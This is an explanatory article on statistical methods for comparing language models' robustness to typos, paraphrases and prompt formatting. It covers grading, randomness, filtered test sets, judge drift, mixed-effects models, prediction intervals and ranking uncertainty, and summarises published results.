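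In a robustness test, a limit on output length can lower a model's score even when its reasoning is no worse. If typos make a model reason for longer, more of its answers hit the limit, and the tester records them as wrong. The perturbed run will then have a higher share of unfinished answers, which testers can check because most APIs report why the model stopped. Guedes de Souza and Panisson scored their results on all questions, on the questions each model finished, and on the questions that all four models finished. On a harder maths set, GPT-OSS 20B led on all questions, and Qwen-3 32B led on the questions that all four finished. Both rankings are legitimate, but the first counts unfinished answers as wrong and the second excludes them. Scoring only finished answers inflates the score of a model that tends to finish the easy questions, so the best solution is a limit high enough that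 hardly any answer reaches it.

### Prompts, tools and tuning

Every model should get the same question wording and system prompt, but in its own chat template. A chat template is the arrangement of markers that a model trained for chat expects around the user's text. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that these models did worse without it, so sending exactly the same characters to every model would put some at a disadvantage.

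Tools such as web search can help a model answer garbled questions, so testers should turn them off if the claim is about models. If the claim is about products, testers should leave the tools on and keep the developer's system prompt, but they then can't attribute a product's robustness to the model alone.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning settings such as temperature for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. This is a reasonable way to treat models fairly when no single value suits them all, but the tuning needs a separate set of questions from the scoring. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that picking the best configuration and quoting its score on the same questions consistently overstated performance. Tuning only on clean questions also affects the outcome, since the best setting for clean text may be a poor one for misspelled text. Most importantly,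 a model's clean and perturbed runs should use the same configuration.

### Reading the answers

How a tester extracts the answer can matter more than any other part of the set-up. For multiple-choice questions, one common method reads the letter that the model writes. Another, likelihood scoring, picks the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would write a different answer.

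Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, ran 12 open-weight models on the same 3,679 questions in 26 ways, varying the order of the options, the layout of the prompt and the scoring method. An honest researcher might use any of the 26 set-ups. The score of Google's gemma4-31b ranged from 31% to 89%. Four models came first under at least one set-up, and mixtral-8x7b's rank ranged from eleventh to first. Two of the four led in only one set-up each, by one question and by three, so there were fewer than four serious contenders. The scoring method had the largest effect. On average, a model answered 60% of the questions correctly in all the option orders, but only 31% under all the scoring methods.

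The scoring method can make a model look fragile when it isn't. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked seven models the same questions using 12 differently worded prompts. With likelihood scoring on a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when a second language model judged the written answers instead. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became more stable, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

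Some fragility remained even with the better grading. On a much harder set of science questions, the correlation between rankings was still only about 0.50, and people who checked Gemma-2's answers found that only 52% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 prompts. A careful grading rule can also do as well as a language model. On maths problems, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave almost the same stability as the language-model judge.

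Researchers can check the grading by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong, separately for each model and for the clean and perturbed runs. If many of them are right, the grading is at fault. Refusals and empty answers need their own category, because a model that declines a garbled medical question has behaved differently from one that answers it wrongly. Without that category, a score can measure knowledge in one model and how well it follows a format in another. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* makes the general point that researchers may need to show that a test measures the same thing in each model before they interpret a difference in scores.

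### Separating randomness from the perturbation

A model may answer the same question differently on two tries. Suppose a model answers 1,000 clean questions twice, and 40 answers go from right to wrong while 40 go from wrong to right. When the tester adds typos, 70 go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right, a net loss of 30 correct answers. Reporting that typos broke 70 answers would overstate their effect, because about 40 of those would probably have changed anyway.

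Setting a fixed random seed rarely removes this variation. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most of the providers it tested, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, didn't let users set a seed, and even where they can, identical output isn't guaranteed. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model pick its most probable next word every time, but differences in hardware can still change the result. It also hides how close the alternatives were.

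The problem is worst on small tests. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, has 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on three maths sets and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on the smaller ones. Moving the same model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points. Switching between two evaluation programs usually changed the score by one or two points, but that was enough to reorder closely matched models. One research team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from a training method, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain when they repeated the test ten times under standard conditions. They recommend at least ten runs on sets this small.

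Repeating questions is a poor use of money on large tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on the MMLU benchmark. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the budget first on more questions and then on varied prompts. A tester with thousands of questions can repeat a few hundred to measure the randomness and spend the rest of the budget on new questions.

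### Test sets built from one model's failures

Researchers who want a hard test often keep only the questions that some model got wrong. For example, *FLEX* (2025), which tests whether models stay fair under adversarial prompts, ran GPT-3.5 five times on each scenario and dropped those where it answered fairly at least three times. GPT-3.5 was therefore bound to do badly on the remaining scenarios.

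If a test set contains only questions that one model failed, every other model looks better by comparison, even if it isn't. Suppose two equally good models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The tester keeps the 300 that the older model missed, and the newer model misses 165 of them too. On this set the old model scores 0% and the new one 45%. The old model would also score above zero if it were run again, because some of its failures were due to chance. The same problem affects a collection of jailbreaks saved because they worked on GPT-4. Their success rate on GPT-4 starts at 100%, so it will almost certainly be lower on the next model.

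Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tried 18 older language models as filters on four benchmarks. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and filtering lowered a model's score most when the model and the filter shared a base. On one benchmark, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% with the strongest filter. Guessing gives about 33% on that benchmark, so part of the change in ranking was probably a floor effect.

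Using several models as filters is better but doesn't remove the problem. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows why. Suppose four models vote and a question is kept if at most one of them solves it. Model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three solves the question. The question is then kept if A fails and removed if A solves it, so A's vote can never raise its score on the remaining questions. On a coding benchmark, Li found that this penalty for voting models persisted when they received the questions in a different prompt format. Filling half of the panel with models from one line also slightly disadvantaged that line's other models, even though they had not voted.

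The cleanest solution is to write or generate new questions by the same method, apply no filter, and run the old and new models on all of them. If the test has to be hard, the models used as filters should come from several developers and should not be among the models being compared. Where neither is possible, *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, offers a useful check. It subtracted the model's average and the question's average from each score, to allow for some models being better and some questions harder. It then compared how each filter's family and other families did on the questions that the filter had selected. A consistent difference would mean that the selection had favoured or penalised the filter's family.

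### When each model needs its own search

For accidental changes such as typos, it is usually right to test every model on the same set of altered questions. Users' typos don't depend on which model they are using, and a shared set lets researchers compare models question by question.

An attacker, however, chooses inputs for the model at hand. To measure how easily someone could make a model fail, researchers need to run a separate search on each model, because inputs found on one may not work on another. Models can also fail on different inputs when there is no attacker. Guedes de Souza and Panisson looked at questions that a model answered correctly with a small output limit and wrongly with a larger one. After they excluded unfinished answers, between 86% and 94% of these questions showed this pattern in only one of the four models. A list of such questions compiled from one model would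 have missed nearly all of those that affected the others.

The search has to be equally thorough on each model, with the same number of tries per request, the same starting points and the same stopping rule. A white-box search on an open-weight model is not comparable to a black-box search on a commercial one, so the tester should run the black-box method on both. Retesting successful inputs on new runs is also worthwhile, because a search keeps any input that worked once, and some of those will not work again.

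It is often best to test a new model with both the old attacks and a fresh search for attacks. If the old attacks fail but the fresh search succeeds as often as it did on the earlier model, the developer has probably blocked those particular attacks without making the model much more robust.

### Automated judges that age

Most large tests use a language model as the judge, especially to decide whether a reply is harmful. The choice of judge can strongly affect the result. Messing had three judges grade 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Adding more responses does not correct for a judge that is too strict or too lenient overall.

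Judges can also become outdated. Some are language models with extra training in grading, and they learn from answers that existed when they were trained. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models such as Gemma-2-9B, then tested them on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, from newer, stronger models such as Gemma-3-12B. On maths problems, every judge picked the right answer less reliably for the newer models than for the older ones. Retraining on newer answers always helped, by up to 7.6 points.

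Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot, which could explain part of the drop but can't be all of it, because judges trained on the newer answers did worse on the older ones in all but one case. Judges seem to grade less accurately when the answers are either newer or older than those they were trained on. The loss was smaller for judges trained on newer answers, which graded old answers about as well as judges trained on the old ones. These experiments used specially trained judges and questions with a definite answer, so they don't show how quickly a general-purpose model becomes less accurate at judging harmfulness as newer models appear.

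A judge's grading errors can distort a comparison between an old model and a new one. Suppose the true attack success rate is 30% on the old model and 5% on the new one, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the successes on both. It wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes on the old model but 10% on the new one, because the new model writes long, helpful-sounding refusals that the judge misclassifies as compliance. The measured success rate then falls by half, from 28% to 14%, although the true rate fell to a sixth of its original value.

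Human labels make it possible to correct this. If m is the measured rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

true rate = (m − f) / (h − f)

For the new model this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. The tester has to estimate h and f for each model separately. Hua and colleagues checked their judge against people on only one model per benchmark. They found close agreement, but that doesn't show that the judge was equally accurate on the other models.

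A reasonable check is to sample responses from each model, in both the clean and the perturbed runs, and have at least two people label them without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict. The sample needs enough successful and failed attacks, which may mean oversampling the successes because they are rare. An error rate of 10% measured on 100 failed attacks has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so detecting a small difference between models would require a larger sample.

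Keeping every raw response also helps, because a tester who wants to compare this year's models with last year's can then grade both sets of responses with one up-to-date judge. The results of Singh and colleagues suggest that this is safer than grading the new responses with the old judge, but the tester still has to check the new judge against human labels on the old responses.

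## Analysing results from several models

Once the measurements are comparable, the tester has one accuracy loss for each model and wants to know what loss to expect from models outside the sample. In an invented example, models A to F come from six developers, and each has answered the same 5,000 questions with and without typos. The typos lowered their accuracy by 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12 percentage points, respectively.

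### A table and a plot

The table counts the right answers that turned wrong when the tester added typos, and the wrong answers that turned right.

| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 2 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| B | 275 | 125 | 3 | 2.2 to 3.8 |
| C | 340 | 140 | 4 | 3.1 to 4.9 |
| D | 450 | 150 | 6 | 5.1 to 6.9 |
| E | 600 | 150 | 9 | 8.0 to 10.0 |
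| F | 750 | 150 | 12 | 10.9 to 13.1 |

If b answers turn wrong and c turn right on a test of n questions, the loss is (b − c)/n. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For model D, the standard error is √(600 − 18)/5,000, or about 0.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is the loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It accounts for the choice of questions and random variation in the answers, but it applies only to model D.

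The most useful plot is a forest plot, which is common in meta-analysis. Each model has a row with a dot for the loss and a bar for the interval, and a vertical line marks zero. In the example, no bar reaches zero, and the bars for A and F are so far apart that the random choice of questions can't explain the difference. The plot also makes it easy to spot a single odd model or two separate clusters, which an average would hide.

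Two more bars belong at the bottom of the plot, one for the average loss and one for the range in which the next model's loss is likely to fall. Plots often omit the second bar. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* that forest plots usually include no estimate of how much the true effects vary between studies.

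### Letting the effect vary by model

A mixed-effects model is a statistical model that estimates some quantities directly, such as the average loss, and treats others as random draws from a population, such as each language model's departure from that average. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, propose models of this kind for AI benchmarks. For the typo test, the equation is

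y = β₀ + u_m + w_q + (β₁ + b_m + d_q) × t + ε

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | 1 if language model m answers question q correctly, otherwise 0 |
| t | 1 if the question has typos, otherwise 0 |
| β₀ | Average accuracy without typos |
| u_m | How far model m's accuracy without typos is above or below that average |
| w_q | How much easier or harder question q is than the average question |
| β₁ | Average change when the tester adds typos (−6 points in the example) |
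| b_m | How far the change for model m differs from the average (+4 points for A, −6 for F) |
| d_q | How far the change on question q differs from the average |
| ε | Everything else, including randomness between runs |

The product b_m × t is the model-by-perturbation interaction. If every b_m were zero, typos would cost every model 6 points. The variance of the b_m values is the between-model variance, and their standard deviation in the example is about 3.85 points. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistics program R, the formula is

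correct ~ typos + (1 + typos | model) + (1 + typos | question)

Each answer is either right or wrong, so statisticians usually fit a version that works in log-odds and then need to convert the estimates back to percentage points.

Many published analyses include u_m but leave out b_m, so they let models differ in accuracy but assume that the perturbation harms all of them equally. Under that assumption, each of the 30,000 pairs of answers in the example counts as a piece of evidence about a single number, and the 95% interval for the average loss shrinks to about 5.6 to 6.4 points. This interval is a fair description of these six models but gives almost no information about others. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends letting the effect of a condition vary wherever the design allows it, unless the software can't fit the resulting statistical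 model.

Attempts to estimate separate effects for each model often fail. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting knowledge about words when they translate, both attempts produced a "singular fit". This usually means that the software has estimated some variance as zero or some correlation as perfect, because the data contain too little information. The study fell back on an equation in which models differed only in their overall level. A better fallback for a typo test is to calculate each model's loss separately and analyse the six losses as six data points. When every model has answered the same questions, this gives nearly the same answer as the full equation and also shows how the models differ.

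*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) found that, for all its models combined, instructions to reason step by step clearly hurt performance on problems with unknown probabilities, relative to control problems. Analysed separately, the mid-sized and large Qwen models showed a strong effect, and two frontier models pointed the same way. The effect was absent in the two weakest models, and one of them, phi3.5, pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to capable models.

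A mixed-effects model also moves the estimate for each language model towards the average, and noisier estimates move further. With 5,000 questions the adjustment is tiny, and F's loss stays at about 12 points. If the standard error of each loss were 2 points, F's estimate would fall to about 10.4, because the largest measured loss is probably inflated by chance. *DEPART*, which covered seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, relied on this adjustment because separate estimates for hundreds of combinations would have been unstable.

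Testers can also treat the models as fixed effects and estimate an interaction for each one. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine document search systems on 30 datasets, with datasets and queries as random effects. One system, ReasonEmbed, came first on 9 of 12 datasets that needed reasoning. But on a set of duplicate questions, it scored 48.5 out of 100, while the other systems built on language models scored 81 to 90. Fixed effects work for comparing these nine systems, but testers can't use them to predict how a tenth would do.

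### Predicting the next model's loss

The six losses have a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 3.85. There are two different 95% intervals to calculate from these numbers:

Average loss: 6 ± 2.57 × 3.85 × √(1/6), or about 2 to 10 points

Next model's loss: 6 ± 2.57 × 3.85 × √(1 + 1/6), or about −4.7 to 16.7 points

The multiplier is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96 because six models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It comes from the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of models. The extra 1 under the second square root accounts for the next model's own difference from the average.

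The second range is the prediction interval. The data show that typos lower accuracy on average in the population these models represent. However, under the same assumptions, a seventh model has about a 10% chance of losing nothing or doing slightly better with typos, even though all six tested models lost accuracy.

Testing more models narrows the interval for the average much more than the prediction interval. With 60 models and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval for the average would be 5 to 7 points, but the prediction interval would still run from about −1.8 to 13.8 because the models would vary as much as before.

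The prediction interval became popular in medical research after Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed a simple formula for it in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009). They argued that researchers focused too much on the average effect and too little on how widely effects vary. Their formula uses a slightly larger multiplier because researchers never observe a study's true effect directly. For six models the multiplier is 2.78, which gives an interval of −5.5 to 17.5 points. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes that choice of multiplier as ad hoc, and the difference hardly matters for a sample this small.

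Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, give a medical example with the same pattern as the typo test. In seven trials, an antidepressant reduced depression scores by 3.57 points more than a placebo, with a 95% interval of 2.17 to 4.97. The widest prediction interval for a new trial ran from 8.1 points better than placebo to 0.94 points worse.

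Mátrai and colleagues also warn against overinterpreting the "95%", which describes how often the method succeeds over many repetitions, not how much of the population any one interval covers. In one simulation with only five studies, 60% of the intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, while a few covered only 20% to 60%. The interval from −4.7 to 16.7 may therefore be wider than necessary or, less often, much too narrow, and the tester can't determine which from the six losses.

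### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that each measured loss is exact. This is nearly true with 5,000 questions, but with 300 the standard error would be about 2 points per model. Six models with identical true losses would then typically show a gap of about 5 points between the highest and the lowest. To correct for this, the tester subtracts the variance due to noise (2² = 4) from the observed variance (14.8), which leaves 10.8, or a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The formula from Higgins and colleagues then gives a prediction interval of −4.1 to 16.1 instead of −5.5 to 17.5.

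The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, and being wrong about this is more serious. If A and B belong to one family, C and D to a second, and E and F to a third, the effective number of models is closer to three than to six. Averaging within each family gives losses of 2.5, 5 and 10.5 points, and the 95% interval for the average across families is about −4 to 16. The tester could no longer be confident that typos lower accuracy even on average.

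A third assumption is that the losses follow a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution, and six losses are too few to test this. If the tester analyses the logarithms of the losses instead, the prediction interval becomes 0.8 to 33 points. This interval excludes zero only because using logarithms assumes that typos never help. In the simulations by Mátrai and colleagues, skewed or two-peaked distributions made little difference to how well the intervals worked on average. But if half of all models lost nothing and the other half lost 12 points, no model's loss would be close to the average of 6.

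Finally, the tester must have no prior reason to expect the next model to lose more or less than the others. Higgins and colleagues call this exchangeability. If A, B and C use step-by-step reasoning and D, E and F don't, and the tester had expected reasoning to help, it makes sense to predict a new reasoning model's loss from A, B and C alone. Their average loss is 3 points, and the prediction interval is −2 to 8. It is narrower, even though it uses only three models, because their losses are so similar. But the tester has to choose the grouping before seeing the results. There are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so an irrelevant characteristic that splits them evenly has a one in ten chance of separating the three highest losses from the three lowest.

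*Should I use fixed effects or random effects* (Gomes, 2022) found in simulations of simple ecological data that having few groups (here, models) did little harm to the estimate of an average effect but made the variation between groups hard to estimate. *Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) studied the same problem with two to eight groups. In the typo example, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.4 to 9.4 points. A report on six models should state this uncertainty, because the prediction interval depends heavily on the standard deviation.

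### Whether to add models, prompts or runs

Generalizability theory is a method from educational testing for finding the sources of variation in scores and which kind of extra measurement would reduce that variation most. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for applied linguists, applies it to language models that grade written work. The data are simulated, so the results illustrate the method and aren't estimates for any real model.

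In Kishore's example, 120 learners of English each write to a professor asking for more time. Three models grade every request from 0 to 5, using four versions of the instructions and five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 ratings. The first step is to divide the variance among its sources. Real differences between the requests account for 67.5%, disagreement between the models about which requests are better for 9.5%, and variation between runs for 6.7%. The rest comes from the prompts, from some models being stricter than others, and from combinations of these.

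The second step predicts how reliable a different design would be. For ranking the requests, the error variance is

V_prompt/P + V_model/M + V_both/(P × M) + V_run/(P × M × R)

where P, M and R are the numbers of prompts, models and runs. V_prompt and V_model measure how much the prompts and the models change the order of the requests, and V_both measures changes specific to one combination of prompt and model. With two prompts, two models and one run, Kishore's figures give 0.052/2 + 0.154/2 + 0.072/4 + 0.108/4 = 0.148. The variance between requests is 1.089, so the generalizability coefficient is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.148), or 0.88. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the scores contained no error of this kind.

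| Prompts | Models | Runs | Ratings per request | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |

Running the same prompt and model five times costs the most in this table and adds the least information. The high agreement between such runs, about 0.93, shows only that one set-up gives consistent results.

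The same approach works for a robustness test, except that the tester is now estimating the average loss. In the typo example, the standard error of that average is 1.57 points. Doubling the number of questions to 10,000 would reduce it only to about 1.56, while doubling the number of models would reduce it to about 1.11. If the tester wanted to know only model D's loss, adding models would not help, and the money would be better spent on more questions and prompts.

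If a certain wording of the instructions makes every model more fragile, only adding more wordings, not more models, will average out that effect. If it makes some models more fragile and others less, adding models also helps. Kishore suggests six to ten wordings, since they take little effort to write, and recommends having two experts check that they are equivalent.

Models count as a random factor, and disagreement between them as error, only if the claim extends beyond the models tested. With four prompts, three models and one run, Kishore's coefficient is 0.93 if the models are treated as random and 0.98 if they are treated as fixed. In the typo example, treating the models as fixed gives a range of 5.6 to 6.4 points for the average loss, and treating them as random gives 2 to 10. Both ranges are correct, but only the second applies to models in general.

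A language model that grades the answers may be stricter with one model than with another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) concludes that only adding judges, not questions, reduces this kind of error.

To decide how to spend a budget, Messing recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in real use. For a typo test, this could mean four models, three prompts and two runs on 200 questions. The tester estimates the variance from each source, divides it by the planned number of models, prompts, questions or runs, and spends the next part of the budget on the source that contributes most to the total. These estimates are rough, so Messing treats the result as a diagnosis rather than a rule to follow mechanically. For example, Kishore estimated the variance in strictness between three models at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

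A high coefficient does not show that the scores are right. Kishore had built a preference for longer requests into the simulated grades of all three models, so no measure of consistency revealed it. It was found only when the model grades were compared with human grades specifically for the effect of length.

### How firm a ranking is

Published results are often ranked tables, and readers tend to remember which model came first. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, audited a ranking from the same study. Eight open model variants from five families each listed the rules, conditions and other parts of a set of prompts. Sarkar ranked the models by how closely their answers agreed when they repeated the task.

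Sarkar tested the ranking with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with different prompts. The computer draws prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then scores and re-ranks all the models on that draw. It does this 10,000 times, and a model's rank stability is the share of usable draws in which it kept its original place.

The last-placed model, gpt-oss:120b, kept its rank in 99% of draws, and the seventh-placed model kept its rank in 86%. The top two each kept theirs in 68%, and the four in the middle in only 27% to 48%. The study had therefore identified the worst model but not the best. The top-ranked model, minimax-m2.1, had completed only 3 prompts, while the runner-up, gemma3:12b, had completed 22.

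The ranking also depended on a choice that Sarkar had not originally recorded. Some models had answered the same prompts in more than one round of testing, and there were two reasonable rules for deciding which results to keep. Switching between them changed the figures for four of the eight models and the ranks of three.

Nobody can now determine which model deserved first place. The provider withdrew four of the eight models on 15 July 2026, and both contenders for first place were unavailable when Sarkar checked in August, less than ten weeks after the last measurement. The audit was possible only because Sarkar had kept the raw outputs.

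Rank stability is a strict measure because it counts a drop of one place the same as a drop of five. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues for reporting a range of plausible ranks for each model. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains how to build such a range from the differences between pairs of models. For each model, the tester counts how many others are clearly better and clearly worse, after allowing for the number of comparisons. In a group of six, a model with one other clearly better and three clearly worse has a plausible rank of second or third.

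In the typo example, a rough calculation can't separate A from B or B from C, but it separates every other pair. A could be first or second, B anywhere from first to third, and C second or third. D, E and F are fourth, fifth and sixth. These ranges cover only uncertainty about the questions, so they don't show where a seventh model would rank.

### Showing that two results are similar

Testers often want to show that an effect is absent, for instance that typos no longer affect a new model. They can establish this with an equivalence test, but not with a non-significant result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests to check whether smaller, cheaper versions of models perform as well as the originals.

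An equivalence test requires evidence that a difference is small, instead of evidence that one exists. The tester first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction, usually with two one-sided tests (TOST). At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

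Suppose typos lower the accuracy of a new model, G, by 1 point, and the equivalence margin is 2 points. On 300 questions, typos turn 9 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, and the 90% interval for the loss is −1.1 to 3.1 points. The test is too small to show either that the loss is statistically significant or that it is equivalent to zero, because the interval includes 0 and extends beyond 2. On 5,000 questions with the same rates of change, the interval is 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the loss is both statistically significant and small enough to count as equivalent to zero.

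In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models had significantly different accuracy in the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, yet all 12 models that scored above the floor passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. That margin matched the benchmark's difficulty levels, but it would be far too wide for most robustness tests, where a loss of 4.8 points matters.

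An equivalence test is only as convincing as its margin, so the tester needs to justify the margin before seeing the data. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, because this was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human graders. It also reported results for margins of 5 and 7 points.

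To support a claim about models in general, an analysis has to treat each model, rather than each question, as a data point. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) did this to compare two ways of reading information from a model's internals. It calculated one difference for each of ten models and tested whether the average difference lay within a set margin. If losses varied between models as much as they do in the typo example, a test with a 2-point margin would need at least 12 models, even if their average loss were exactly zero.

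Large effects in opposite directions can also average out to near zero, as they did in the language comparison in *DEPART*. To claim that typos will hardly affect the next model, the tester has to show that the whole prediction interval lies inside the margin.

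## What tests show for typos, paraphrases and layout

Two papers from 2024 did much to raise the question. According to *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), Sclar and colleagues showed that changing only a prompt's format could shift accuracy by up to 76%, and Mizrahi and colleagues argued that testers should use many wordings instead of one. Models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers disagree about whether better models are less sensitive to such changes.

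### Losses in eight models

*Brittlebench* is among the broadest recent tests. Romanou and colleagues ran eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with subjects from school science to graduate-level physics, and altered the questions in four ways. They made word-level changes, including typos, missing small words such as "of", and stray spaces, and padded each end of the prompt with five spaces, quotation marks or blank lines. They also added text, such as a persona for the model or an emotional appeal, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions.

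The table shows each model's accuracy on the original questions and how many percentage points it lost under the most harmful change of each kind. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
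| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

These are worst cases, so they overstate the effect of a typical change. The largest of several measured losses also tends to be inflated by chance, and Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once. Their default setting gave every word a 50% chance of a typo, a rate few people reach when typing.

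Word-level changes lowered all eight models' accuracy by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, and the most accurate models lost almost as much as the least accurate. Losses from padding varied more, from under 1 point to over 21. Padding with quotation marks alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also included worked examples, the same padding left it at 10.7%, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Each model had to put its answer inside a special tag, so many of these replies probably contained no answer that the software could find. If so, part of that loss reflects how well a small model follows a format when the prompt looks odd.

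The GPT-5 row shows results with minimal reasoning. In that setting, GPT-5 scored lower on the original questions than a Qwen model with four billion parameters, so the results don't describe GPT-5 as most people would use it for hard questions. Romanou and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on its performance. More reasoning would surely raise its accuracy, but it might not reduce the loss from typos, because GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning in the test described earlier.

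### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Romanou and colleagues also asked why a model's answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. One reason is that some questions are harder than others. The other is that a model can answer one version of a question correctly and another version incorrectly.

Let p_q be the share of versions in which the model answers question q correctly, and let p be the average of these shares over all questions. Because every answer is either right or wrong, the total variance is p(1 − p), and it splits exactly into two parts:

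p(1 − p) = variance of p_q between questions + average of p_q(1 − p_q)

The variance between questions reflects item difficulty, and the variance between versions of the same question reflects sensitivity to the prompt. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time over four versions of each question, which makes the total variance 0.1875. If it gets three quarters of the questions right in every version and the rest wrong in every version, all of the variance is item difficulty. If it gets every question right in exactly three versions, all of it is prompt sensitivity. If it gets half of the questions right in all four versions and the other half right in two, item difficulty contributes 0.0625 and prompt sensitivity contributes 0.125, two thirds of the total.

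In *Brittlebench*, the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. The prompt's share was over half on MMLU and GPQA, but item difficulty dominated on the other four benchmarks.

The share describes how a model's errors are distributed, not how fragile the model is. A model with very few errors can have a high share if those few appear or disappear depending on the wording. The share is also an upper bound, as Romanou and colleagues point out, because with a single run it includes ordinary randomness. Harsher changes would raise the share, so it is only meaningful for comparing models that faced the same changes.

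### The case that robustness comes with mastery

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become robust on a task simply by becoming good at it. They gave nine open-weight models 100 examples from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from classifying film reviews as positive or negative to answering graduate-level science questions. Each example came in 24 versions that combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures and three noise conditions (none, altered spacing, or random characters at both ends). They counted a model as consistent on an example only if it gave the same answer, right or wrong, in all 24 versions.

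Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each additional point of accuracy went with about 1.05 more points of consistency. On the film reviews, where every model scored 95% to 97%, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, because it will probably improve along with performance.

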